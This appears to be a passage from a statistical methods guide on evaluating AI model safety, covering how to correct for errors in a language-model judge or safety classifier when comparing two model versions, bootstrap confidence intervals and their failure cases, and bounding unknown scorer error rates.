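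Cross-fitting works well for a small classifier that trains in minutes, but it is awkward for a language-model judge whose instructions a person has revised by hand. That person would have to redo the revisions $K$ times, each time without remembering the held-out labels. It is then better to finalize the instructions on one set of labelled responses, freeze the judge, and have people label a fresh sample for the correction.

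## Comparing two models when the scorer errs differently on each

An evaluator who has paid for 500 human labels on version A's responses will want to use them for version B as well. In the running example, that can reverse the result. Take the earlier case in which the scorer has 90% sensitivity on both versions, but a specificity of 95% on A and 92% on B. On the target mix it flags 10.53% of A's responses and 11.69% of B's. If the evaluator corrects both rates with the Rogan–Gladen formula and A's error rates, the results are

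$$\hat\theta_A=\frac{10.53\%-5\%}{0.85}=6.5\%,\qquad \hat\theta_B=\frac{11.69\%-5\%}{0.85}=7.9\%,$$

and B looks worse by 1.4 points. With B's own specificity, the second rate is (11.69% − 8%)/0.82 = 4.5%, and the effect is −2.0 points, the true value.

### Shared and separate calibration

In shared calibration, people label one model's responses, and the evaluator applies the resulting sensitivity and specificity to every model. With 500 labels per calibration set, comparing ten models takes 500 labels, instead of the 5,000 needed to calibrate on each model separately, and adding an eleventh model takes no more. Under either design, changing the judge requires no new labels, because the evaluator can run the new judge on the responses people have already labelled.

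When both versions share one calibration set, the specificity cancels out of the numerator and the corrected effect is

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{shared}}=\frac{\hat f_B-\hat f_A}{\hat J}.$$

The correction multiplies the raw difference by $1/\hat J$, so it can't change the sign as long as $\hat J$ is positive. It also multiplies the standard error by about the same factor, so it rarely changes whether the interval includes zero. Shared calibration can therefore change the estimated size of an effect, but it is almost no help in deciding which version is safer.

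Fiedler derives the bias that results when the scorer's error rates differ. If the calibration set comes from A, the bias in the effect is

$$\frac{\theta_B\,(Se_B-Se_A)-(1-\theta_B)(Sp_B-Sp_A)}{J_A}.$$

In the running example, only the specificity differs, by 3 points, so the bias is 0.955 × 3/0.85 = 3.4 points, which moves the estimate from −2.0 to +1.4. With a J of 0.3, the same 3-point gap would cause a bias of about 9.5 points.

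Sharing is tempting because it works so well when the error rates really are equal. By the delta method, the variance for unrelated responses is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat f_A)+\operatorname{Var}(\hat f_B)}{J^2}+\frac{(f_B-f_A)^2}{J^4}\left[\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}+\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right],$$

where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are again the numbers of labelled non-violations and violations. More scored responses shrink the first term, and the second is tiny when the raw difference is small. If the scorer had 95% specificity on both versions, 500 random labels on A and an unlimited supply of scored responses would give an interval of about ±0.25 points. PPI++ with 500 random labels on each version could not do better than about ±2.1. But the formula gives the same precision when the error rates differ. With 92% specificity on B, the interval would run from about +1.2 to +1.5, and nothing in the calculation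 would indicate that the true effect is −2.

### Why PPI++ offers no way round this

PPI++ normally needs labels from the model under test. An evaluator might hope to keep its narrower intervals and still label only A's responses, by writing

$$\hat\theta_B=\bar Y_A+\lambda\,(\hat f_B-\hat f_A),$$

where $\bar Y_A$ is the human-labelled violation rate in A's calibration set and $\hat f_A$ is the scorer's flagged rate on the same responses. Fiedler shows that this turns back into Rogan–Gladen.

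The bracket is no longer zero on average, because A and B have different violation rates. If the scorer's error rates are equal, its average is $J(\theta_B-\theta_A)$, so the estimate is unbiased only if

$$\theta_A+\lambda J(\theta_B-\theta_A)=\theta_B,\qquad\text{which requires}\qquad\lambda=\frac1J.$$

Within the calibration set, the human-labelled rate, the flagged rate and the estimated error rates also satisfy $\bar Y_A=(\hat f_A+\widehat{Sp}-1)/\hat J$ exactly. Substituting this gives

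$$\hat\theta_B=\frac{\hat f_A+\widehat{Sp}-1}{\hat J}+\frac{\hat f_B-\hat f_A}{\hat J}=\frac{\hat f_B+\widehat{Sp}-1}{\hat J},$$

which is the Rogan–Gladen estimate for B.

The weight $\lambda$ serves a different purpose when the labels are borrowed. It must then equal 1/0.85, or about 1.18, and it grows without limit as the scorer gets worse, whereas the weight of 0.44 used with A's own labels would fall towards zero.

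### Fiedler's simulations and the biology reversal

Fiedler first simulated two models whose true accuracies differ by 5 points. In one set of runs, J was always 0.05 higher for the better model while the judge's overall quality varied. Shared Rogan–Gladen intervals contained the true difference too rarely even at moderate values of J, and did worse at low ones. In the other set, J for the weaker model stayed at 0.3 while the gap in J grew from 0 to 0.3. When the gap reached 0.3, the shared correction had more bias and lower coverage than the raw scores. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections avoided much of the bias but gave noisy estimates. Separate PPI++ kept close to 95% coverage as J fell and remained fairly stable as the gap grew.

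The tests on real data used MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, where an answer key supplies the truth. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the right one. A random third of the questions served for calibration, and the shared correction used only Qwen's labels. (Sensitivity here is the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer.)

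In biology, Gemma 3 was more accurate by 4.8 points. The estimates, in points with 95% intervals, were:

| Method | Labels | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0 | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Shared Rogan–Gladen | 239 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Separate Rogan–Gladen | 478 | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
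| Separate PPI++ | about 239 | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| Separate PPI++ | 478 | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

The raw difference already had the wrong sign, and the shared correction made it larger. Dividing −12.7 by 0.38, Mistral Large's J on Qwen, gave −33. Mistral Large's J on Gemma 3 was only 0.09, mainly because it accepted 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers, compared with 99% of Qwen's. The other judge also accepted 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers, so the cause may be how Gemma 3 wrote up its reasoning rather than either judge.

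PPI++ got the sign right but overshot by about 9 points, and three of its four intervals exclude the true value. The four estimates are far from independent, because they all use the same random third of the questions. With J near zero, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labelled answers, and Gemma 3 may have done unusually well on that third by chance. Chance would rarely produce an error this large, though, and Fiedler advises serious doubt about any estimator when the judge is this poor.

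### When J and its gap look fine

Fiedler proposes using labels on both models to compute two diagnostics, J for each model and the gap in J, both with confidence intervals. These gave a clear warning in biology, where the gap was −0.29 for one judge and −0.35 for the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

In mathematics they did not. J ranged from 0.40 to 0.67, and the intervals for the gap included zero for both judges. Gemma 3 was ahead by only 0.3 points, but the shared correction put it behind by 8.9 points with Mistral Large (interval −15.6 to −3.0) and by 5.7 with Gemma 4 31B (−10.6 to −1.0). Separate PPI++ with the same number of labels put it behind by 0.9 and 0.8 points, and its intervals contained the true difference. With Mistral Large, the shared correction's estimate of Gemma 3's accuracy was 7.3 points too low, and the bias formula accounts for 5.4 of those points.

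A gap in J is a poor guide to this bias because J adds sensitivity and specificity, while the bias depends on a weighted difference between their gaps. J may hardly change when one falls and the other rises on one model, even though their effects on the bias add up, and it changes a lot when both fall, even though the effects partly cancel. On the engineering questions, Mistral Large's specificity was 15.9 points lower on Gemma 3 than on Qwen, with an interval that clearly excluded zero, and its sensitivity was 5.5 points higher. The interval for the gap in J included zero (−0.25 to +0.04), so checking J did not reveal the problem. The shared correction put Gemma 3 ahead by 20.8 points (12.2 to 31.9), when the true lead was 1.2.

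Evaluators should compare sensitivity and specificity separately. Even in mathematics, Mistral Large's sensitivity was 6 points lower on Gemma 3, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

Even separate comparisons can miss a gap that matters. In the running example, a specificity gap of 1.8 points would hide B's improvement. With 500 random labels on each version, the standard error of the gap is about 1.5 points, so a test would detect it only about one time in five. Fiedler therefore treats the diagnostics as warning signs rather than acceptance criteria.

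### What carries over to safety scoring

The sizes of these errors are a poor guide to those of a good safety classifier. MMLU-Pro measures capability, its questions have one right answer, and the judges were weak, with J between 0.09 and 0.67, compared with 0.85 for the scorer in the running example. The algebra applies to any yes-or-no label, but the weights on sensitivity and specificity depend on how common the positive label is. Sensitivity matters most when a model answers three-quarters of the questions correctly, and specificity when it breaks the rule on 5% of prompts.

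This failure is easy to reproduce with safety data. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, OpenAI Moderation flagged Llama-3's responses 4.2 percentage points more often than Llama-2's, while the rates from human labels differed by only 0.8 points. OpenAI Moderation's J on Llama-2 was about 0.30. Applying that calibration to both models would increase the estimated difference from 4.2 points to 14.3.

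### Testing whether the calibration transfers

The mean-residual test in Landesberg and Narayan's *Causal Judge Evaluation* measures the relevant bias directly. The evaluator first uses trusted labels from one model configuration to fit a function $f$, which converts the cheap judge's score $S$ into the trusted score it predicts. For every other configuration, people label a further 50 to 200 responses, and a t-test checks whether

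$$E\bigl[Y-f(S)\bigr]=0,$$

where $Y$ is the trusted label. If the average error is zero, the estimated level for that configuration is unbiased. If the test rejects zero, the evaluator either refits the function with labels from that configuration or withholds the claim about its level.

Landesberg and Narayan fitted the calibration function to their standard Llama configuration and tested it on the other four, with GPT-5's scores as the trusted labels. The clone, the modified prompt and the larger model passed. The configuration designed to be unhelpful failed. Its mean residual was −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the calibrated scores overstated its quality. They withheld its absolute score but kept its place in the ranking, because the error was too small to change the order.

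A second failure occurred when GPT-4o-mini graded its own solutions to programming problems. With unit tests as the ground truth, the mean residual was −0.065. A company that uses one of its own models as a safety judge should run the same check.

The test covers only the average, so a scorer could be too harsh on mild responses and too lenient on serious ones and still pass. Landesberg and Narayan suggest repeating the check within each tenth of the score range when subgroups matter.

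### Why passing the test is not enough

A shift of 31 points is easy to catch. But safety comparisons often depend on a difference of 2 points, and a small audit can miss a scorer bias larger than that.

In the running example, A's Rogan–Gladen correction counts each flagged response as 1.12 violations and each passed response as −0.06. Applied to B, this overstates the violation rate by 3.4 points. The t-test would miss this bias about 70% of the time with 200 human labels on B, and about 90% of the time with 50. A non-significant result here mostly reflects the size of the audit, and under this rule an evaluator who labels fewer responses is more likely to pass.

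An equivalence test assumes the scorer's average error is too large unless the audit shows otherwise. Before anyone labels the audit sample, the evaluator sets the equivalence margin, which is the largest average error that would be tolerable. The scorer passes only if the whole confidence interval for the mean residual, usually a 90% interval for a test at the 5% level, lies inside that margin. If the audit sample is too small, the scorer fails because the interval is too wide.

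Meeting this standard takes many labels. For a 2-point effect, a margin of ±1 point is already generous. Even if the scorer were equally accurate on A and B, 200 random labels would give an interval of about ±3 points for the mean residual. Fitting inside ±1 point would take about 1,850 labels, and then only if the observed average error were zero. With that many human labels, B's violation rate could be estimated to within ±0.9 points without the scorer. Labelling a larger share of the flagged responses would reduce the total needed, but the audit is rarely worthwhile for a single comparison.

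The audit labels are better used to correct B's estimated rate. If they come from a random sample of B's responses, adding the mean residual to that rate gives a prediction-powered estimate, which is unbiased whether or not the scorer changed. Landesberg and Narayan mention this correction but prefer to refit the function or withhold the claim. For a violation rate, always applying the correction seems safer than applying it only after a failed test, because the test can miss bias that would then go uncorrected. The interval should then include the uncertainty from the audit sample.

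### When reuse is reasonable

Lee and colleagues defend reusable calibration because Rogan–Gladen, unlike PPI, stays unbiased when the violation rate changes. They argue that it is realistic to assume constant sensitivity and specificity if the judge and its instructions stay fixed.

Landesberg and Narayan compared their method with Rogan–Gladen on 9,999 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers. When the calibration and test data matched, both methods had close to 95% coverage, but their method's intervals were nine times narrower, partly because it used the judge's continuous score instead of a yes or no. They then varied the share of wins in the calibration set from 30% to 70% while keeping the share in the test data near 51%. Their method's estimates became biased by up to 14 points in either direction, while Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points.

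Two versions with different violation rates have this mismatch. Suppose the scorer in the running example were equally accurate on both versions. If the evaluator used A's labels to convert the scorer's flags into probabilities of a violation, and applied those probabilities to B, the 2-point improvement would shrink to about 0.9 points. An evaluator who has to use one calibration set for both versions should therefore share the scorer's sensitivity and specificity between them, not the probability that a flag is correct.

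Fiedler accepts the result but questions the assumption behind it. Lee and colleagues also list that assumption as a limitation, because response length, style or prompt type may affect the judge. Their argument is strongest when one model is tracked over time and only the prompt mix changes, and weakest when two models are compared, because a new version often changes the features that cause the judge to err. Evidence from MMLU-Pro and OpenAI Moderation supports using separate labels for each model in that case.

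As a compromise, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses, correcting within each group and combining the results. Suppose the scorer's specificity is 96% on brief refusals and 76% on refusals that go on to offer related advice. If 5% of A's harmless responses are of the longer kind and 20% of B's are, the overall specificities are 95% and 92%, as in the running example. A's labels would then work for B within each group. Grouping by a feature of the response is safe here because each version keeps its own mix of responses and the grouping only corrects the scorer. But a random 500 of A's responses would contain only about 23 of the longer refusals, and the resulting uncertainty in the 76% would add more than 2 points to the standard error of B's rate, an increase as large as the effect.

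Reuse is most defensible when earlier audits with a stated margin have covered similar models and that margin is small compared with the effect. Fiedler notes that much of the promised saving disappears until the judge is shown to be stable, because checking stability requires labels from each model. Later comparisons can benefit once stability is established.

### Separate corrections in the running example

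Suppose that the scorer alone labels 2,000 responses from each version on the target mix, and that people label further random samples as well. With specificities of 95% on A and 92% on B, the typical results are:

| Correction | Human labels | Estimated effect (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Rogan–Gladen | 500 on A | +1.4 | −0.9 to +3.7 |
| Separate Rogan–Gladen | 500 on each | −2.0 | −6.4 to +2.4 |
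| Separate PPI++ | 250 on each | −2.0 | −5.2 to +1.2 |
| Separate PPI++ | 500 on each | −2.0 | −4.3 to +0.3 |
| Separate, half the labels on flagged responses | 500 on each | −2.0 | −3.7 to −0.3 |

Of the two designs that use 500 labels, the shared correction has the narrower interval, but that interval does not contain the true effect. The design in the last row uses the scorer's verdicts to choose which items to label, then weights the labels to account for that choice. It is the only design here whose typical interval excludes zero.

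If both versions answered the same prompts, people should label both answers to each prompt they sample. The evaluator can then apply PPI++ to the differences. Let $d_i$ be B's human label minus A's on prompt $i$, and $\hat d_i$ the same difference between the scorer's labels. The estimate is

$$\hat\Delta=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m d_j+\lambda\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat d_i-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\hat d_j\right),$$

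where people have labelled $m$ prompts and only the scorer has labelled the other $n$. The estimate needs no assumption that the scorer errs alike on A and B, and it keeps the precision gained from pairing.

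## Bootstrap intervals and when they fail

The comparison of A and B now involves standardisation, a scorer correction and related responses, and combining their variance formulas by hand is laborious. With the bootstrap, the evaluator instead resamples the data many times, repeats the whole analysis on each resample and uses the spread of the results to form a single interval. This is often accurate, but it fails in several situations common in safety evaluations, most importantly when the scorer makes errors.

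### How resampling works

Repeating a study many times would show how much its estimate varies, but that is usually too expensive. The bootstrap instead uses the sample as a stand-in for the population. The evaluator draws $n$ observations at random with replacement from the original $n$, so some appear more than once and about 37% don't appear. The evaluator then recomputes the estimate and repeats the process perhaps 2,000 times. The spread of these estimates approximates the sampling error.

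For example, across the ten jailbreak families, B's violations minus A's were −6, −4, −3, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, +1 and +3, which total −10 on 200 prompts, or −5 points. One bootstrap draw might include family 1 twice and leave out family 4, which gives −15 on 200 prompts, or −7.5 points. Over many draws, the estimates have a standard deviation of 3.94 points, which equals the clustered standard error from the sandwich formula.

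For a simple average like this, the formula is quicker, but the bootstrap is more useful when the formula is hard to derive. Fiedler used one resampling procedure for raw differences, percentage changes, and both shared and separate calibration, without working out a variance for each.

### The procedure for a corrected comparison

1. Within each prompt category, draw prompt families with replacement, as many as the category had. Keep all of a family's prompts, repeated runs and responses from both versions together. If A and B answered different prompts, resample each log separately.
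2. Resample each version's calibration set separately, again by family, and keep each human label with the scorer's label for the same response. (If the labelled responses belong to the families in step 1, they should stay with those families instead.)
3. Re-estimate the adjustment weights, or refit the models that predict the violation rate.
4. Re-estimate the scorer's sensitivity and specificity, or the weight $\lambda$ in PPI++, and correct each version's rate within each category.
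5. Average the corrected rates over the target mix and subtract A's rate from B's.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 at least 2,000 times and form the interval from the results.

If the evaluator chose the target mix and the scorer in advance, both stay fixed across bootstrap resamples. If people labelled flagged responses at a higher rate than passed ones, the evaluator should resample the two groups separately and keep the selection weights.

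Leaving out a bootstrap step can make the interval too narrow. In the Rogan–Gladen correction for version A, a full bootstrap would give roughly the same interval as the formula, 3.4% to 9.6%. If the evaluator skipped steps 2 and 4 and treated the scorer's error rates as known, the interval would shrink to between 4.5% and 8.5% and contain the true rate in about 79% of studies instead of 95%. Resampling the jailbreak families separately for A and B would break up the pairs and make the interval for the comparison too wide, raising the standard error from 3.9 to 7.7 points.

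### Turning the draws into an interval

The percentile interval is the simplest bootstrap interval. The evaluator sorts the 2,000 estimates and takes the values that cut off 2.5% at each end. For the ten families, that gives −13.0 to +2.5 points.

The reverse percentile interval measures how far the draws fall from the original estimate and reflects those distances around it. If $q_{0.025}$ and $q_{0.975}$ are the percentile limits, the interval is

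$$\bigl[\,2\hat\Delta-q_{0.975},\;\;2\hat\Delta-q_{0.025}\,\bigr],$$

here −12.5 to +3.0. The two intervals are nearly the same when the draws are symmetric around the estimate. They differ a great deal when the bootstrap reproduces a bias, because the reverse interval subtracts that bias while the ordinary one adds it again.

The studentised interval also computes a standard error within every draw. It replaces the fixed multiplier 1.96 with quantiles of

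$$t^*=\frac{\hat\Delta^*-\hat\Delta}{SE^*},$$

where the stars mark quantities from a draw. The interval runs from $\hat\Delta-t^*_{0.975}\,SE$ to $\hat\Delta-t^*_{0.025}\,SE$. This usually improves coverage in small samples, because it allows for the standard error itself being uncertain. It needs a reliable standard error in each draw, and a draw with almost no variation can produce an enormous $t^*$.

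The bias-corrected and accelerated interval, or BCa, keeps the percentile method but changes which percentiles it uses. The lower one is

$$\alpha_1=\Phi\!\left(z_0+\frac{z_0-1.96}{1-a\,(z_0-1.96)}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, $z_0$ depends on the share of draws below the original estimate, and $a$ measures skewness. Replacing −1.96 with +1.96 gives the upper one. For the ten families, $z_0$ and $a$ are both about −0.03, so BCa uses roughly the 1.6th and 96.4th percentiles, and the interval is about −14 to +2.

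The name "bias-corrected and accelerated" (BCa) is misleading here, because the method corrects only for bias and skewness that appear in the resampling. It does not correct for a scorer that produces too many false positives.

### The wild bootstrap for few clusters

The percentile and BCa intervals are too narrow with ten families, because the spread of the bootstrap draws matches the standard error from the uncorrected sandwich formula. The wild cluster bootstrap usually does better with few clusters. It keeps every family in every draw and randomises the signs of their errors. Colin Cameron, Jonah Gelbach and Douglas Miller published an influential study of it in 2008.

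To test whether the true effect could be zero, the evaluator flips a coin for each family and reverses the sign of its B-minus-A total on tails. Ten families have only 1,024 possible sign patterns, so a computer can try all of them. In 34% of the patterns the effect is at least 5 points in one direction or the other, so the observed −5 is quite compatible with no effect. To test another value, the evaluator subtracts the total it implies from each family before flipping the signs. The 95% interval contains every value that the test does not reject at the 5% level:

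| Method | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|
| Percentile | −13.0 to +2.5 |
| BCa | about −14 to +2 |
| Sandwich with CR2 and 9 degrees of freedom | −14.4 to +4.4 |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | −15 to +5 |

In a regression, the evaluator refits the model with the effect fixed at the value being tested, flips the signs of the residuals one whole family at a time, and compares the studentised results.

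The method assumes that the families' errors are roughly symmetric. Five families have only 32 sign patterns, and two of them always match the observed result exactly, so the smallest possible p-value is 6.25% and no finite 95% interval exists. Random weights with more than two possible values avoid this limit, but they don't add the information that more families would.

### Scorer errors survive resampling

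Take the earlier case in which the scorer's lower specificity on B makes the safer version look 1.2 points worse. An evaluator who resamples the responses with their flags attached will find the same false alarms in every draw, in about the same proportion. On average over the draws,

$$E^*\bigl[\hat f_B^*-\hat f_A^*\bigr]=\hat f_B-\hat f_A,$$

so the draws centre on +1.2, not −2. The interval is about the same as the one from the ordinary formula, and taking 100,000 draws instead of 2,000 only locates its limits more precisely.

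Landesberg and Narayan measured how much coverage each part of the correction restores. On the raw judge scores, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 0 of 50 runs with different random seeds. They then calibrated the scores with a small set of trusted labels and compared three ways of computing the interval, using 250 to 2,500 prompts with 5% or 25% of them labelled:

| Interval on calibrated scores | Coverage |
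|---|---|
| Clustered standard error, calibration treated as fixed | 15% to 52% |
| Jackknife added for the uncertainty in the calibration | 70% to 89% |
| Bootstrap with refitting and bias correction | 93% to 99% |

The jackknife leaves out one group of labels at a time, refits the calibration and measures how much the estimate changes. This adds the missing variance but does not correct the bias from fitting and applying the calibration to the same responses. The bootstrap in the last row resamples whole prompts, refits the calibration in every draw and adds the average error on labelled responses left out of the fit, as in cross-fitting. Coverage was nearly the same with 500 draws as with 2,000.

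With 1,000 prompts and 5% of them labelled, about 90% of the total variance came from calibration. A standard error that omits this variance is about a third of the right size, which by itself would cut coverage to about 46%. The clustered interval's coverage was only 21% in that setting, so bias probably contributed too. The 90% figure is specific to that design, and calibration's share falls as people label more responses. In the Rogan–Gladen example for version A, it was about 60%.

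The coverage figures exclude the configuration designed to be unhelpful, for which the calibration was known to fail, so the 95% applies only where the calibration is valid for the model being tested. In the running example, refitting A's correction in every bootstrap draw and applying it to B would still produce an interval centred on +1.4.

Good coverage isn't enough either. Landesberg and Narayan's intervals from reweighted logs had 98% to 99% coverage because they were very wide, but the estimates from those logs ordered pairs of configurations no better than chance.

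### When the classifier's label is an explanatory variable

A bootstrap can reproduce classification errors if the evaluator builds them into the draws. Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron (2026), in *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels*, show how to do this for a regression in which the classifier's label is an explanatory variable. In a safety evaluation, an example would be a regression of human-labelled violations on a classifier's label for whether the prompt was adversarial or the response showed some behaviour. The usual safety evaluation does not fit this setup, because the scorer labels the outcome.

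The researcher has a large dataset with the classifier's labels and a much smaller outside sample that also has true labels. The outside sample gives $F_+$, the share of false positives, and $F_-$, the share of false negatives. Both are shares of all items, unlike the error rates implied by specificity and sensitivity.

Ordinary resampling uses the same labels to generate and to analyse the new data, so it does not reproduce the bias from the classifier's errors. To estimate that bias, the fixed-label bootstrap treats the classifier's labels as true, generates new outcomes from them, corrupts the labels at the measured error rates, and runs the regression on the corrupted labels. It takes the shift from the original estimate as the bias. Christensen and colleagues prove that this method has the right variance in large samples but generally the wrong bias, because it puts the errors in the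 wrong places.

Suppose that half the prompts are in English, and that 10% of the English prompts and 50% of the others are adversarial. The classifier wrongly labels 1% of the prompts in each group as adversarial. The fixed-label bootstrap can create false positives only among prompts labelled plain, and English has more of those, so it turns 1.3% of English prompts and 0.7% of the others into false positives, instead of 1% of each. If language also matters in the regression, the simulated bias will be wrong.

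The coupled-label bootstrap draws a "true" label and a classifier label together for every item. Each item has probability $F_+$ of becoming a false positive and $F_-$ of becoming a false negative, whatever its original label. Otherwise the two new labels agree and nearly always match the original label. The new outcome depends on the drawn true label, while the regression uses the drawn classifier label.

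Christensen and colleagues add two adjustments for finite samples. One redraws $F_+$ and $F_-$ each time to allow for the limited size of the outside sample. The other, a matrix rotation, matters when very few items carry the label. They tested the methods on 10,000 simulated datasets of 8,000 items each, with 707 items in the outside sample and half of all items truly positive:

| Method | Coverage with 1.1% of labels wrong | Coverage with 3.4% wrong |
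|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resampling | 15.5% | 0.0% |
| Fixed-label | 73.2% | 70.8% |
| Coupled-label | 85.1% | 72.6% |
| Coupled-label with both adjustments | 94.5% | 92.7% |

The ordinary interval was unreliable when just over 1% of the labels were wrong. The fixed-label method did worse with a larger sample. Its coverage fell from 73.2% to 64.9% with 32,000 items, even though the error rate was half as high, because the interval had narrowed around the wrong value.

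The paper recommends the adjusted coupled-label bootstrap in all situations, which seems too strong for rare labels. When 5% of items were truly positive and 3.4% of labels were wrong, the bootstrap's coverage was 79.4%, compared with 84.6% for an existing formula-based correction. A third of the true positives were mislabeled in that design, so both methods had few correctly labeled positives to use.

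Christensen and colleagues also applied the methods to 16,315 job advertisements, of which a language model had marked 2.4% as offering remote work. Ordinary regression estimated the gap in log wages between remote and other jobs at 0.65, with an ordinary bootstrap interval of 0.60 to 0.70. The adjusted coupled-label bootstrap gave 0.90, with an interval of 0.75 to 1.06. This method uses a reverse percentile interval, although Christensen and colleagues call it a percentile interval. The simulated errors lowered the bootstrap draws by about 0.25, to roughly 0.40, so an ordinary percentile interval would have moved further from the corrected value.

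Whether the repair works depends on how the classifier's real errors are distributed. The theory assumes that false positives, as a share of all items, are unrelated to the other variables in the regression. If the classifier had the same specificity in every language, English would have more false positives, 1.3% against 0.7%. The fixed-label bootstrap, not the coupled-label one, would then have the right bias. An evaluator can check this by comparing error rates between groups in the labelled sample, if the sample is large enough and records each item's group.

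### Few violations and rates at zero

If a sample contains no violations, every bootstrap resample also contains none, so the interval is 0% to 0%. With one violation in 100 responses, the percentile interval runs from 0% to 3%, while the exact interval reaches 5.4%. The bootstrap upper limit is too low in both cases, which can make a model look safer than it is. An exact or Wilson interval is better for a single rate, and Newcombe's interval is better for a difference between two rates.

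The same problem can go unnoticed in a corrected rate. If the human labels show no violations that the scorer missed, the scorer's estimated miss rate is zero in every bootstrap draw. Lee and colleagues' added counts, or an exact upper limit for the miss rate, would keep some of the uncertainty about that rate.

Setting negative estimates to zero causes a different failure. Andrews (2000), in *Inconsistency of the Bootstrap when a Parameter is on the Boundary*, analyses a mean that cannot be negative and is in fact zero. Across repeated studies, about half the estimates would be exactly zero. In the bootstrap, the share of zeros depends on the original sample's average. It is 16% if that average was one standard error above zero and 84% if it was one below, and collecting more data doesn't remove this dependence.

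The resulting interval tends to be too cautious. In the earlier working paper *A Simple Counterexample to the Bootstrap* (1997), Andrews found that two kinds of percentile interval both contained zero more often than their stated level implies. For a Rogan–Gladen estimate, evaluators can avoid this by keeping negative values in the draws and cutting off only the finished interval at 0%. An interval that lies entirely below zero suggests that the calibration doesn't fit the test data.

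### A scorer with J near zero

Rogan–Gladen divides by the estimate of J, so a draw with an estimate near zero can return almost any violation rate. In Fiedler's biology test, Mistral Large's J on Gemma 3 was 0.09, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25. About one draw in nine would have had a negative J, which reverses the direction of the correction. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) warns of inaccurate results with weak instruments, where the estimate also divides by something that may be close to zero.

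The resulting interval is usually too wide to use, like those from Fiedler's separate Rogan–Gladen corrections. Discarding the draws with a negative J would make the interval look better without making the scorer more informative. Using PPI++ or reporting the human-labelled rate alone is safer.

### The worst of many attempts

According to *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics*, the bootstrap can also give misleading results for a maximum or minimum. Safety evaluations often report similar quantities, such as whether an attack succeeded at least once or which jailbreak worked best.

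Suppose an evaluator makes 50 attempts at a harmful goal and one succeeds. If the bootstrap resamples attempts, 36% of the draws will omit that success, and the goal will wrongly count as safe. Goals with no successes can never gain one, so the estimated share of goals with at least one success is too low. Resampling whole goals, each with all 50 attempts, avoids this because a goal's result is then the same in every draw that includes it.

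Picking the most successful jailbreak has the opposite bias. If 20 jailbreaks all have a true success rate of 10% and each is tried on 100 unrelated prompts, the best will appear to succeed about 16% of the time by luck. Resampling adds more random variation, so the best jailbreak in a typical resample will reach about 18%. Choosing the jailbreak on one half of the prompts and estimating its success rate on the other half corrects this bias.

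### Matching and weak overlap

An evaluator with separate logs might pair each of B's prompts with the most similar prompt in A's log and average the score differences. Abadie and Imbens (2008), in *On the Failure of the Bootstrap for Matching Estimators*, show that the standard bootstrap is generally invalid for this kind of estimate, even with a single continuous matching variable and a large, well-behaved sample.

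Their 2006 working paper attributes the failure to abrupt changes in nearest-neighbour matches, which can switch after a tiny change in the data. Resamples also contain duplicates and gaps that the original sample did not have, so the bootstrap does not reproduce the distribution of how often each response serves as a match. Its variance estimate therefore does not converge to the true variance, and it may be too small.

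Otsu and Rai (2015) give a valid wild bootstrap for this case in *Bootstrap inference of matching estimators for average treatment effects*. Evaluators can also use standardisation or the doubly robust estimator instead of matching. Grouping prompts into a few broad categories, as in the running example, does not have this problem.

Weak overlap can make any of these methods fail. Suppose A's log had only two adversarial prompts. If the evaluator resampled the whole log, about 14% of the draws would contain neither prompt, so they would have no adversarial rate to standardise. Resampling within categories would put two adversarial prompts in every draw, but it wouldn't add evidence. If A behaved well on both prompts, every draw would give it a 0% rate on adversarial prompts, and the interval would be far too narrow, as it would be with the ordinary formula. With either method, the evaluator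 would need to test A on more adversarial prompts or make a narrower claim.

Very uneven weights have a similar effect, because a resample can only repeat the weights already in the log. In Landesberg and Narayan's raw data, the estimated tails of the weights were heavy enough to imply infinite variance for all four configurations. The ordinary bootstrap for an average is not valid when the variance is infinite.

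### A scorer fitted to the labels being resampled

If someone has tuned the scorer on the calibration labels, resampling those labels won't reveal the overfitting, because the scorer will look too accurate in every draw. The evaluator needs a fresh sample of human labels.

A less obvious version occurs when the evaluator refits a small classifier or calibration curve in every draw. Resampling can put copies of the same response in different cross-fitting groups. With five groups assigned at random after resampling, about 55% of the labelled responses in a draw have a copy in another group. The fitted model was therefore trained on many of the responses used to check it, so its errors look too small and the correction is too weak. Evaluators can prevent this by assigning prompt families to groups once, before resampling, and keeping every copy in its family's group.

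## Intervals when an error cannot be estimated

The corrections described so far need human labels on both versions, and an evaluator doesn't always have them. The provider may have kept the scorer's verdicts but deleted the responses, or the annotators may disagree about what counts as a violation. The logs may also omit a confounder, such as how skilled each attacker was. Scoring more prompts won't supply the missing information. The evaluator can still set a limit on the size of the error, work out which effects are compatible with the data under that limit, and report the whole range. Econometricians call this partial identification.

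### The range of effects

Suppose nobody has labelled any responses in the running example. On the target mix, the scorer flags 10.5% of A's responses and 11.7% of B's. Past audits of similar models put its sensitivity at 90% and its specificity somewhere between 92% and 95%. A higher specificity means fewer false alarms, so the corrected violation rate rises with it:

| Assumed specificity | Version A | Version B |
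|---|---|---|
| 92% | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| 95% | 6.5% | 7.9% |

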